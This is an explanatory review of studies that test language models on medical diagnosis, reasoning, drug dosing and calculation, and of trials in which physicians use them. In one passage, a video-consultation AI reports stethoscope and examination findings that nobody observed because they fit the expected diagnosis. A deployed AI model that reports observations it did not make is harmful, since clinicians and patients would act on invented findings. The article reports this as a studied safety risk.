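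Rao and colleagues disabled web search and left optional reasoning settings off to compare the base models, though a few, such as o1, reason by design. These restrictions probably lowered the scores, and Attia calls the results a baseline rather than a ceiling. Medical students marked the answers, with one student per answer. Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor, objects in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) that this makes the marking somewhat subjective. The objection seems minor, since the students matched answers to a fixed key and the scores barely changed between runs, which different students usually marked. The key is a bigger worry, because experienced physicians can disagree about which diseases belong on a list.

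### The area of a pentagon

Rao and colleagues also designed a single score, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM), to penalise models that are good at some stages and bad at others. They plot a model's accuracy on a chart with five equally spaced axes, one each for differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions, and join the points to make a pentagon. The score is the area of that pentagon divided by the area for a perfect model.

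Each pair of neighbouring axes forms a triangle whose area depends on the product of the two accuracies. With accuracies *a* to *e* in order around the chart, the score simplifies to:

PrIME-LLM = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5

A model that scores 0.9 in all five domains gets an overall score of 0.81. A model with four perfect scores and one of 0.5 has the same average but gets 0.80, so a serious weakness in one domain lowers the overall score by only 0.01.

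The score also depends on the order of the axes. A model with three perfect domains and two at 0.5 gets 0.60 if the weak domains are apart and 0.65 if they are adjacent. A model with the same average but equal scores in every domain gets 0.64, less than the uneven model with adjacent weak domains. The models Rao and colleagues evaluated were weakest in differential diagnosis and testing, which the paper lists next to each other.

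Across the 21 models, overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and PrIME-LLM from 0.64 to 0.78. Multiplying accuracies together widens their spread (0.81 squared is 0.66, and 0.90 squared is 0.81), so the wider range is weak evidence for Rao and colleagues' view that the index reveals differences that accuracy hides. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The separate scores for each domain are more informative than the index.

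### When the right answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their example, the correct option had been "Reassurance". A model that had worked out that the patient needed only reassurance should choose the replacement, but one that had learned which answers tend to go with which descriptions might pick another familiar option.

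A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models answered both versions of those 68.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
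| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

A similar problem arises in practice when a referral letter suggests three diagnoses and the patient has a fourth. A physician who picked the best of the three would be dangerous, and on this evidence several of the models might have done that.

But a more innocent explanation is that exam writers seldom make "none of the other answers" correct, so a sensible test-taker learns to choose the best of the real options. Students might also do worse on the altered questions, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any people on them. The clinician rejected 32 questions, which suggests that it is often debatable whether every remaining option is wrong.

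DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two reasoning models, had the smallest drops. That gives some reason to expect smaller drops from current models, nearly all of which can reason before answering. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2026. The closest study is *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), which also removed the correct option but replaced it with an option to abstain. The models it tested stayed highly confident and failed to abstain. They also stayed confident when the researchers added wording that made the clinical picture sound increasingly uncertain.

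Other evidence suggests that these models' errors come more from mishandling clues than from missing medical knowledge. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorts by cause 928 wrong answers about patients with gastrointestinal symptoms. It attributes 54.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors to misinterpreting a key clue, 39.1% to ignoring one, and none to missing knowledge. For the older GPT-3.5, missing knowledge accounted for 19.3% of errors.

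### Changing one's mind

Medical schools have a test called script concordance for how well people use clues. Test-takers read about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then get one new fact and judge how far it should change their mind. For example, they might read that Mrs Hale's physician suspects an overactive thyroid, then learn that she has lost 4 kg without trying. They usually answer on a scale from "much less likely" through "no change" to "much more likely".

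Experts often disagree about such questions, so an answer's score depends on how many panel members chose it. If six of ten say "more likely", three say "much more likely" and one says "no change", then "more likely" earns a full point. "Much more likely" earns half a point, because half as many experts chose it, and "no change" earns a sixth.

In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The version in *NEJM AI* (2025) covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest at 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The reasoning models did at least as well as students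 on several of the sets, but worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

The o1-preview result is striking because that model outscored physicians on most of Brodeur's tests. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident who led the script concordance study, is also one of Brodeur's co-authors. The studies measured different skills, and a model could be excellent at proposing diagnoses from a full description but poor at judging how much one more fact matters.

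The models' main fault was overconfidence. They chose extreme answers too often and rarely answered that a new fact changed nothing. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. For a patient, that could mean an unnecessary scan or a drug stopped without good reason.

Some of the gap may come from how the models used the scale. A model that answers "much more likely" when most experts say "more likely" loses credit despite moving in the right direction, and a developer could probably fix this fairly easily. Reacting to an irrelevant fact is a more serious error. The scoring also favours attending physicians, because their training is similar to that of the experts on the panels. A model with better judgement than the panel would lose points wherever its answers differed from theirs.

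It is unclear whether reasoning makes the problem worse. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some techniques meant to improve reasoning increased the overconfidence. The reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, but o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest. Large changes in confidence can also be appropriate. In the simulated oral exams of *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the models whose confidence shifted most as they gathered information tended to improve most in accuracy.

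Nobody seems to have published script concordance results for models released in 2026 either. In November of that year, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that can generate new questions. Its premise is that models do well on specialty board questions and worse on complex medical reasoning. That is some evidence that the problem hasn't gone away, but it can't replace running the same 750 questions again.

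### Who the models were compared with

Other sceptics object to the comparisons between models and physicians. When *Science* published Brodeur's paper, five British academics commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. They mostly praised the methods but disputed what people would conclude from the results. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thought the press release was too optimistic in claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to list diagnoses as a second opinion, without treating anyone.

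Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the emergency experiment included no analysis of which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might have been concentrated among elderly people or those who spoke little English. A much larger study could check this, but it would have been hard with this sample, because o1 missed the diagnosis at triage in only 25 of the 76 patients, and splitting them by age and language would leave very few in each group.

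Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London objected that the cases were text-only and had been prepared for teaching. The second point doesn't apply to the emergency patients, whose records Brodeur and colleagues used unedited. Faisal also argued that results from Boston reveal little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. He called for models trained on British and European data, and leads a project to build one.

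Microsoft's system kept a large lead even when the physicians had their usual references, the lack of which is a common complaint about these tests. In Brodeur's comparisons on management and on the landmark cases, the physicians could use the internet and UpToDate, a clinical reference service. The conditions sometimes favoured the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician, AMIE outscored the unassisted clinicians in McDuff's study even though they had seen the patients' test results and AMIE had not.

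Another complaint is that the physicians had to use a chat window, when they don't normally take a history by typing. Typing may well have made them seem less warm or thorough than they are in person. It is less likely to explain AMIE's lead on diagnosis, since AMIE diagnosed about as well from transcripts of the physicians' chats as from its own.

The objection that many of the physicians were working outside their field is harder to answer. Generalists attempted Microsoft's specialist puzzles, and in Brodeur's study internists diagnosed emergency patients at triage. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi's *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which expert physicians' accuracy was 15.8% higher than the models', while non-experts were only 0.6% ahead. Many of those models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are now old.

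A newer study, *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, also supports this case. The physicians' initial diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 90.8% of 120 patients, compared with 65.0% for ChatGPT-5.2. However, the physicians saw the patients in person, while the models worked from structured data and chest X-rays.

### Cases the models may have seen

Takahashi and colleagues suspect that models do well on vignettes partly by recalling them. They cite a study in which GPT-4 was much less accurate on unpublished cases than on published ones. Against this, Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview scored only about 6 points lower on journal cases published after its training data ended than on earlier ones.

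This check is weaker than it sounds. The published percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones, so the difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and the results fit anything from no benefit from memorisation to a benefit of about 23 points. The later score is better evidence than the comparison, because o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis for 25 of the 34 later cases and can't have memorised their discussions during its initial training. The emergency records and the unreleased landmark cases also make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results as a whole. Carneiro agrees, but thinks only a prospective study, on patients who have not yet arrived, could rule it out.

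Some of the sceptics' own evidence may have the same problem. Rao's cases are on a public website, so if the models had already seen them, their true performance on differential diagnosis would be even worse than their scores.

### Seeing and hearing the patient

A patient typing into a chat window may not mention that she is struggling to breathe, but a physician on a video call would see it. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested whether a model could also detect such signs. The system, Google's AI co-clinician, has one agent that processes video and audio and speaks to the patient, while a second tracks the possible diagnoses and directs the first on what to ask or examine next.

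Ten residents from hospitals in Boston and California played patients in 20 scenarios, which Shah and colleagues chose because the diagnosis depended on something visible or audible. Each resident spoke to Google's AI co-clinician, a version of it without the planning agent, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and one of three experienced physicians. The residents held 30 consultations of each kind and scored them with checklists written for each case.

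| Part of the consultation | AI co-clinician | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how urgently the patient needs care | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Communication and counselling | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Treatment steps | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Checking for warning signs | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Physical examination | 51.5% | 73.2% |

The physicians also scored higher on differential diagnosis, 84.2% to 73.3% on a general rating scale, so the lead that models have in text did not hold in this test. GPT-Realtime did far worse than either, scoring 20% on warning signs, though it could only request still frames from the video.

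AI co-clinician did some impressive things. It watched a patient use an asthma inhaler, noticed she was holding it too far from her mouth, and coached her until she used it properly. It guided another patient through a shoulder test that revealed an injured tendon. But in a case of suspected myasthenia, a disease that weakens the muscles, it asked the patient to "follow my finger", which was impossible because the AI has no finger. It also failed to screen a depressed patient properly for self-harm.

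The model sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, such as sounds heard through a stethoscope, because they fitted the expected diagnosis. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and consider it a new kind of safety risk. A test based on text vignettes could not have exposed the problem, because the findings are already written down.

The gap on treatment depended on the scoring. On the general scale, AI co-clinician's management plans scored 81.7%, about 8 points below the physicians' 90.0%. On the case checklists, the gap was 19 points. Shah and colleagues think that general scales, which earlier studies of text chat relied on, can miss dangerous omissions when a system is fluent and polite. But the checklists could be harsh. In a case of unstable angina, a warning of a possible heart attack, the system insisted that the patient go to an emergency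 room but lost credit for not saying which tests should follow.

The study may have favoured the physicians. They knew they were being compared with AI and were probably on their best behaviour. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, and they were scoring senior doctors from the same two medical centres. Shah and colleagues did not also run the 20 scenarios by text chat, so it isn't clear how much of the physicians' lead came from the video call rather than the choice of cases or the scoring.

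## Whether medication errors come from missing knowledge or missing context

A model may recommend the wrong drug or dose because it lacks a fact about the drug, such as the level of kidney function at which the dose should be lowered. Or it may have the right facts about the drug but misjudge the patient or the care system, as when the model in the NHS study told a frail woman to restart four heart medicines.

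If models make medication errors because they lack drug facts, a drug reference and a calculator should remove most of those errors, and a company could add both fairly quickly. Those aids should help little if models misjudge the patient, which can happen in two ways. Sometimes the deciding fact is missing from the record, so nobody relying on the record could use it. At other times the fact is there, but the model gives it too little weight.

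### Mrs Hale gets pneumonia

Suppose Mrs Hale, the invented 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, develops pneumonia at home. Her notes mention a serious penicillin allergy, so her physician considers levofloxacin, an antibiotic from a different group, the fluoroquinolones. The US label gives 750 mg once a day for five days as a usual course for pneumonia caught outside hospital. But the kidneys clear levofloxacin, so the dose depends on how well hers work. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* notes that adverse drug reactions often result from overdosing, frequently because of impaired kidney function.

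Mrs Hale's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 0.9 mg/dL. That looks normal. However, creatinine comes from muscle, and a small 82-year-old has little of it, so a normal level can hide weak kidneys. Physicians allow for this with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

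For Mrs Hale, who weighs 57 kg, this gives:

(140 − 82) × 57 ÷ (72 × 0.9) × 0.85 = 43 mL/min

For a clearance between 20 and 49 mL/min, the labeled dose is still 750 mg, but taken every 48 hours. Over five days she would take three tablets instead of five. She also takes iron tablets, which bind to levofloxacin in the gut and reduce how much of it she absorbs, so she should take the antibiotic at least two hours before or after the iron.

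Two different mistakes would put her back on a daily tablet. A model that left out the multiplication by 0.85 would get 51 mL/min, just above the range for the reduced dose. A model that used the whole formula but with the three-year-old weight in her record, 66 kg, would get 50. A calculator would prevent only the first mistake. Someone who saw only the prescription could not tell which mistake the model had made.

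Suppose Mrs Hale also ruptured her Achilles tendon two years ago in Spain while taking ciprofloxacin, another fluoroquinolone. A Spanish clinic treated her, but nobody told her physician at home, and the injury isn't in her record. The US label says to avoid levofloxacin in patients with a history of tendon rupture, so the 48-hour schedule would be as wrong as the daily one, and she would need an antibiotic from another group. A model may well be able to state this warning, and a drug reference would include it anyway, but neither helps unless someone asks Mrs Hale whether an antibiotic has ever caused her trouble.

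### Giving models a drug reference

The most direct test of the first explanation is retrieval, which means giving a model passages from drug references or guidelines to use when it answers. Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025), in *DrugRAG*, first tested 11 unaided models on 141 multiple-choice questions from a study resource for the US pharmacist licensing exam. The scores ranged from 46% for two small Llama models to 92% for GPT-5. They then added retrieval to five of the models in three steps:

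1. OpenAI's o3 reads the question and picks out three to six key medical terms.
2. The terms go to Medical Chat, a commercial model specialised in medicine, which returns up to 200 words on the drug, including its uses, dose limits and reasons to avoid it.
3. The model under test receives the question together with this text, and an instruction to base its answer on the text.

In the table, the last column is the gain divided by the share of questions that the unaided model got wrong.

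| Model | Unaided | With retrieval | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 21 | 39% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 13 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 10 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 7 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 9 | 36% |

Every model improved, so missing facts clearly cause some errors. But retrieval removed only between a quarter and two-fifths of them, and this was on exam questions, which state everything about the patient that the reader needs. Some of the remaining errors were probably of a kind that a passage about a drug can't fix. When Kazemzadeh and colleagues looked at the unaided answers, they found models that slipped in arithmetic, mixed up units or gave the target for a blood sugar measure when the question asked them to calculate one. (They also found pure errors of fact. Several models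 kept confusing Tavist with Tavist ND, two products that contain different antihistamines.)

The gains may also overstate how much a reference book would help. Medical Chat alone scored 85% on the same questions, higher than any of the five models scored with its help. A weak model may have picked up hints from a stronger one instead of learning a fact and reasoning from it. Kazemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They didn't try retrieval with the models that did best unaided, such as GPT-5, which got only about 11 questions wrong, so the study can't show whether those models would benefit.

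On the RxQA questions, similarly, the drug label helped AMIE and the physicians much more with easy questions than with hard ones.

### Calculations with and without tools

Doses and risk scores allow a cleaner test, because researchers can supply the formula and the arithmetic separately. Most of this research uses MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with questions based on 55 medical calculators. The corrected version has 1,100 test questions. Answers from equations must fall within 5% of the reference value, and scores must match it exactly.

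*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that putting the rules for each calculation into the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. The accuracy of a related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the questions. Adding step-by-step instructions made almost no further difference.

Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, using its reasoning mode, search and other tools. It solved 140. Of the 58 that remained, 29 looked like real mistakes by the model, 19 came from faults in the benchmark and 10 were too ambiguous to judge. From these results, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the original failures to failure to recall formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to misreading the patient's note.

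This is the best evidence for the first explanation. It also shows how easily a benchmark can make models look worse than they are. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators that produced the reference answers. In one widely used score of long-term illness, a misspelt variable name meant that patients with liver disease got no points for it, so a model that counted the disease correctly would have been marked wrong.

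Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, used programs instead of a language model to do the arithmetic. GPT-5.5 turned the published rules for each calculator into a small program, which the researchers checked against eight worked examples and sent back for repair if it failed. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each note and filled in the values the program needed. This combination answered 86.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.7% for the best model that did everything in one go with a single example to follow, and 69.5% for Qwen3-8B when trained to answer the questions directly.

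Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of the values correctly, but the 55 calculators need about six values each on average (328 in total), and one wrong value can make the answer wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the model would get all six right 86% of the time (0.975⁶), almost exactly the accuracy that Zhong and colleagues observed. They report that the remaining failures were concentrated in interpreting the clinical text and in matching the answer format the benchmark expects. So once a program handles the formula, most of the remaining errors are like using Mrs Hale's old weight. Krohn-Grimberghe also saw this kind of mistake, in models that took a blood result from the wrong hospital admission.

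A final answer can hide mistakes in a calculation when two errors cancel out or the tolerance is generous. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) proposes marking the stages of a calculation separately. According to Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of published results, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under step-by-step marking.

In all these tests, the question makes clear what to calculate and the note contains the values. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed both kinds of help. Its 118 tasks were phrased as a clinician might phrase them, for example by asking how much danger a patient with chest pain is in without naming a score. The model had to decide which calculators applied and find the values in a database of patient records. It could search the web for formulas and run calculations in Python.

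All 23 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed substantial weaknesses even with these tools, which suggests that missing knowledge was not the whole problem. They failed to choose all the calculators that a task required, struggled to get the right data out of the records, and often did the arithmetic themselves when they could have used Python. Zhu and colleagues did not test clinicians. GPT-5 helped to write the tasks and invent the patients' data, so the benchmark may contain oddities that a hospital's records would not.

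These are mostly tests of risk scores and laboratory formulas, and there is less evidence on doses. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a case series in which models gave inaccurate and inconsistent doses for patients with kidney impairment. A case series can show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

### A second look at the NHS failures

The strongest evidence for the missing-context explanation is the NHS study of medication reviews, which found six contextual failures for every factual one. But Normand and colleagues inferred from the type of each failure whether a drug reference would have helped, and didn't test retrieval directly.

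Some of the failures classed as contextual look like gaps in knowledge. In nine of the 51 cases of overconfidence, the model missed a specific safety concern, such as methotrexate prescribed without folic acid. In four of the 23 cases where the model had the right goal but an unsafe way of reaching it, it advised abruptly stopping a drug that patients need to come off gradually. A good drug reference covers both points. Adding these 13 cases to the 25 factual errors gives 38 of 178 failures, or 21%, that a reference might have prevented.

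A further 30 failures came from misunderstanding how the NHS works. Normand and colleagues see these as evidence of "a gap in base knowledge", since few written sources explain British prescribing habits. A guide to local practice might fill that gap, but a drug reference wouldn't, because the missing knowledge isn't about drugs. Even a guide might not be enough, since the model made its ramipril mistake despite the warning in the prompt.

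That leaves 110 failures, or 62%, which is still a clear majority but well below six to one. The biggest group is 42 cases in which the model acted before gathering information it needed. It could not have gathered any, because Normand and colleagues gave it one attempt at each patient and no way to ask questions or look anything up. The missing free-text notes might also have recorded that a frail patient wanted fewer tablets. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore be a sensible guess from poor data, although a careful pharmacist in the same position would have said what was missing.

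### Specialised tools against general models

If missing knowledge were the main problem, specialised clinical tools should outperform general models. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI retrieve medical literature and reference material to answer clinicians' questions. Three recent comparisons produced conflicting results on whether this makes them better than general models.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models did better than both clinical tools. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. The first draft relied on exam questions and OpenAI's HealthBench, with an OpenAI model as the only judge. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee objected that this favoured OpenAI's GPT-5. The referee also complained that the researchers typed questions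 into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through a direct programming connection, which may produce different answers.

In response, Vishwanath and colleagues added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them. The three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 physicians ranked the general models higher. However, no system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others. OpenEvidence was weakest on clarity, where it scored 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities rated, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Part of the gap therefore comes from how clearly the answers were written,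 which has little to do with whether a dose is right.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, stands by the results and says the group disclosed its interests as the journal requires.

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They showed physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and asked which was better. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's was 21.1 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost. Physicians tended to favour longer answers on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83%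 of its comparisons.

In the third comparison, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, also put retrieval-based clinical tools ahead of general models.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 100 questions typed into a hospital's own GPT, plus exam and HealthBench questions | 620 questions typed into OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench | 100 cases that primary care physicians sent to specialists |
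| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 models in the main analysis |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence | Four |
| Scoring | 12 physicians rated each answer separately; AI judges for HealthBench | 149 physicians chose between two answers | A model checked each plan against specialists' ratings of harm |
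| Who led | General models | Clinical tool | Clinical tools |

The general models did better on questions from a chatbot, and OpenEvidence did better on questions from its own users, so each set of questions seems to suit its winner. Clinicians probably ask a chatbot and a reference tool for different things. Adam Rodman, who also worked on NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. This fits the idea that retrieval helps more with facts than with judgement, though it is only an anecdote from one physician.

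OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, who don't work for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 finished the survey. Those 149 may not be typical, but the tool also led among those without an OpenEvidence account and, by a smaller margin, on the HealthBench questions.

Even if the clinical tools are better, retrieval may not be the reason. Feng and colleagues let the general models search the web, so every system they compared could look things up. In NOHARM, most of the severe errors were omissions, so the test rewards thoroughness. When Wu and colleagues told the systems to give complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, presumably because the clinical tools' makers had already written similar instructions. The clinical tools stayed ahead, but evidently some of their lead had come from instructions rather than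 retrieval. These products differ in their underlying model, sources, instructions and length of answer, so comparing them can't isolate what a reference adds.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would use one model and vary only the information it receives. Pharmacists could find out what is missing from the records of a few hundred real patients by interviewing them and calling the other clinics that treat them. The model would then review each patient's medicines under four conditions.

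| | No drug reference or calculator | Drug reference and calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Record as it stands | A | B |
| Record plus the missing facts | C | D |

Suppose the model gets 45% of patients right in A. If that rises to 80% in B and only 50% in C, the model mainly lacked drug facts. The reverse would mean it mainly lacked facts about the patient. If B and C are both low and only D is high, the model needed both kinds of facts, as in Mrs Hale's case, where the ruptured tendon matters only to someone who knows the warning on the label. If D is also low, the model chooses badly even with all the facts it needs, which is the failure Parsons expects. No published study seems to have run all four conditions on the same patients.

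A fifth condition would leave out the same facts but let the model request them. If the model did as well as in condition D, the missing information would be a design problem that a developer could solve by letting the model talk to the patient. If it did poorly, that would mean it doesn't identify which facts are missing.

The sample should include many patients whose medicines are fine, since GPT-4o raised more false alarms about drug interactions when it could search the web. The reviewers should decide on the right answer before seeing the model's, which the NHS reviewer did not do. Physicians and pharmacists should review some of the same patients under the same conditions as the model. Clinicians normally have a drug reference and can question the patient, so a difference between a physician in D and a model in A would reflect much more than skill.

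## What happens when physicians use the models

According to a figure cited by Wu and colleagues, the group behind the NOHARM benchmark, 66% of American physicians use language models. These physicians treat the model as an adviser and make the decisions themselves. In most trials, AI-assisted physicians, who can consult a model while working on a case, do better than unassisted ones but no better than the model alone, and sometimes much worse than it.

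### Two trials of GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six of the unpublished "landmark" cases that Brodeur's group later used to test o1-preview. All the physicians could use search engines and medical references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

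The same group reported a second trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. The design was similar, but the 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients.

| | Diagnosis (median score) | Management (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 74% | 35.7% |
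| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 added 2 percentage points to the physicians' diagnosis scores (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) and 6.5 points to their management scores (2.7 to 10.2). Only the gain in management scores was statistically significant.

If models were simply good at diagnosis and bad at treatment, the physicians should have gained more on diagnosis. GPT-4's own scores do fit that picture. Working alone, it led the unassisted physicians by 16 points on diagnosis, compared with 7.3 points on management, a lead that could be due to chance. But the physicians who used it picked up only about an eighth of its lead on diagnosis and nearly all of its lead on management. How good a model is at a task is evidently a poor guide to how much it will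 help a physician do it. (o1-preview later scored 89% on the management cases, so there was far more to gain than GPT-4 could offer.)

### Why GPT-4 helped with one and not the other

The contrast may be partly due to chance. The two gains differ by 4.5 points, but a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true difference between −3 and 12. The trials are therefore compatible with GPT-4 helping equally on both tasks, or slightly more on diagnosis.

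The management trial also gives a reason to doubt that the kind of task was responsible. Some of its questions were about diagnosis, such as what might explain a lung nodule that a scan had found by accident. GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 12.1 points on those questions, compared with 6.1 on the questions about management decisions. The larger figure is imprecise (3.1 to 21.0) because fewer than half of the completed cases included a diagnostic question, but it suggests that physicians can use a model's help with diagnosis.

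The format of the answers may matter more. In the diagnosis trial, physicians could list only three diagnoses and three next steps, so they often had to drop an idea of their own to use one from GPT-4. In the management trial, they could list as many items as they liked. The rubric gave points for every reasonable item and deducted none for wrong ones, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4 group might have scored better just by writing more. That group also spent about two minutes longer on each case, whereas the physicians who used GPT-4 for diagnosis took no longer than the others. Goh and colleagues also suggest a more favorable explanation, that consulting the model made physicians pause and consider the patient's circumstances.

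Physicians may also form a first impression of what is wrong and then dismiss advice that contradicts it. They did use GPT-4 in all 22 of the surviving diagnosis transcripts, but they may have prompted it badly. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts, while the physicians chose what to type. Physicians who already used GPT-4 at least monthly gained 5 points on diagnosis and the rest gained nothing, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that experience helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that Goh and colleagues proposed explanations such as poor prompting and anchoring on a first idea but did not test them.

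### One hundred electronic consultations

Wu and colleagues tested assisted physicians again in 2026, with a newer model and cases closer to everyday practice. The cases came from NOHARM, their benchmark of electronic consultations between primary care physicians and specialists, which they built in four steps:

1. Three physicians sampled from 4,356 consultations at Stanford and picked 149 candidates. They changed details such as ages and test results so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties.
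2. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, 17,278 in all. Merging the duplicates left 4,249, covering tests, medicines, procedures, counselling, referrals and follow-up.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9.
4. Specialists chose ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should make no difference to the advice. This produced 1,000 variants.

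Leaving out an action rated 7 to 9 counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 to 3 counts as an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 are for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The further a rating is from 5, the worse the potential harm, and 1 and 9 stand for severe harm. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

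The main score gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the raters had decided that Mrs Hale's plan should include stroke protection (24), a kidney test (8) and a follow-up visit (1). A plan that left out only the kidney test would cover 25 of the 33 points, a recall of 76%. If it also recommended something mildly inappropriate (1), then 25 of the 26 points' worth of advice it gave would be sound, a precision of 96%. The final score combines the two:

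F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 85%

A plan that left out only the stroke protection would have a recall of 27%, however good the rest of it was.

A language model did the marking. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78).

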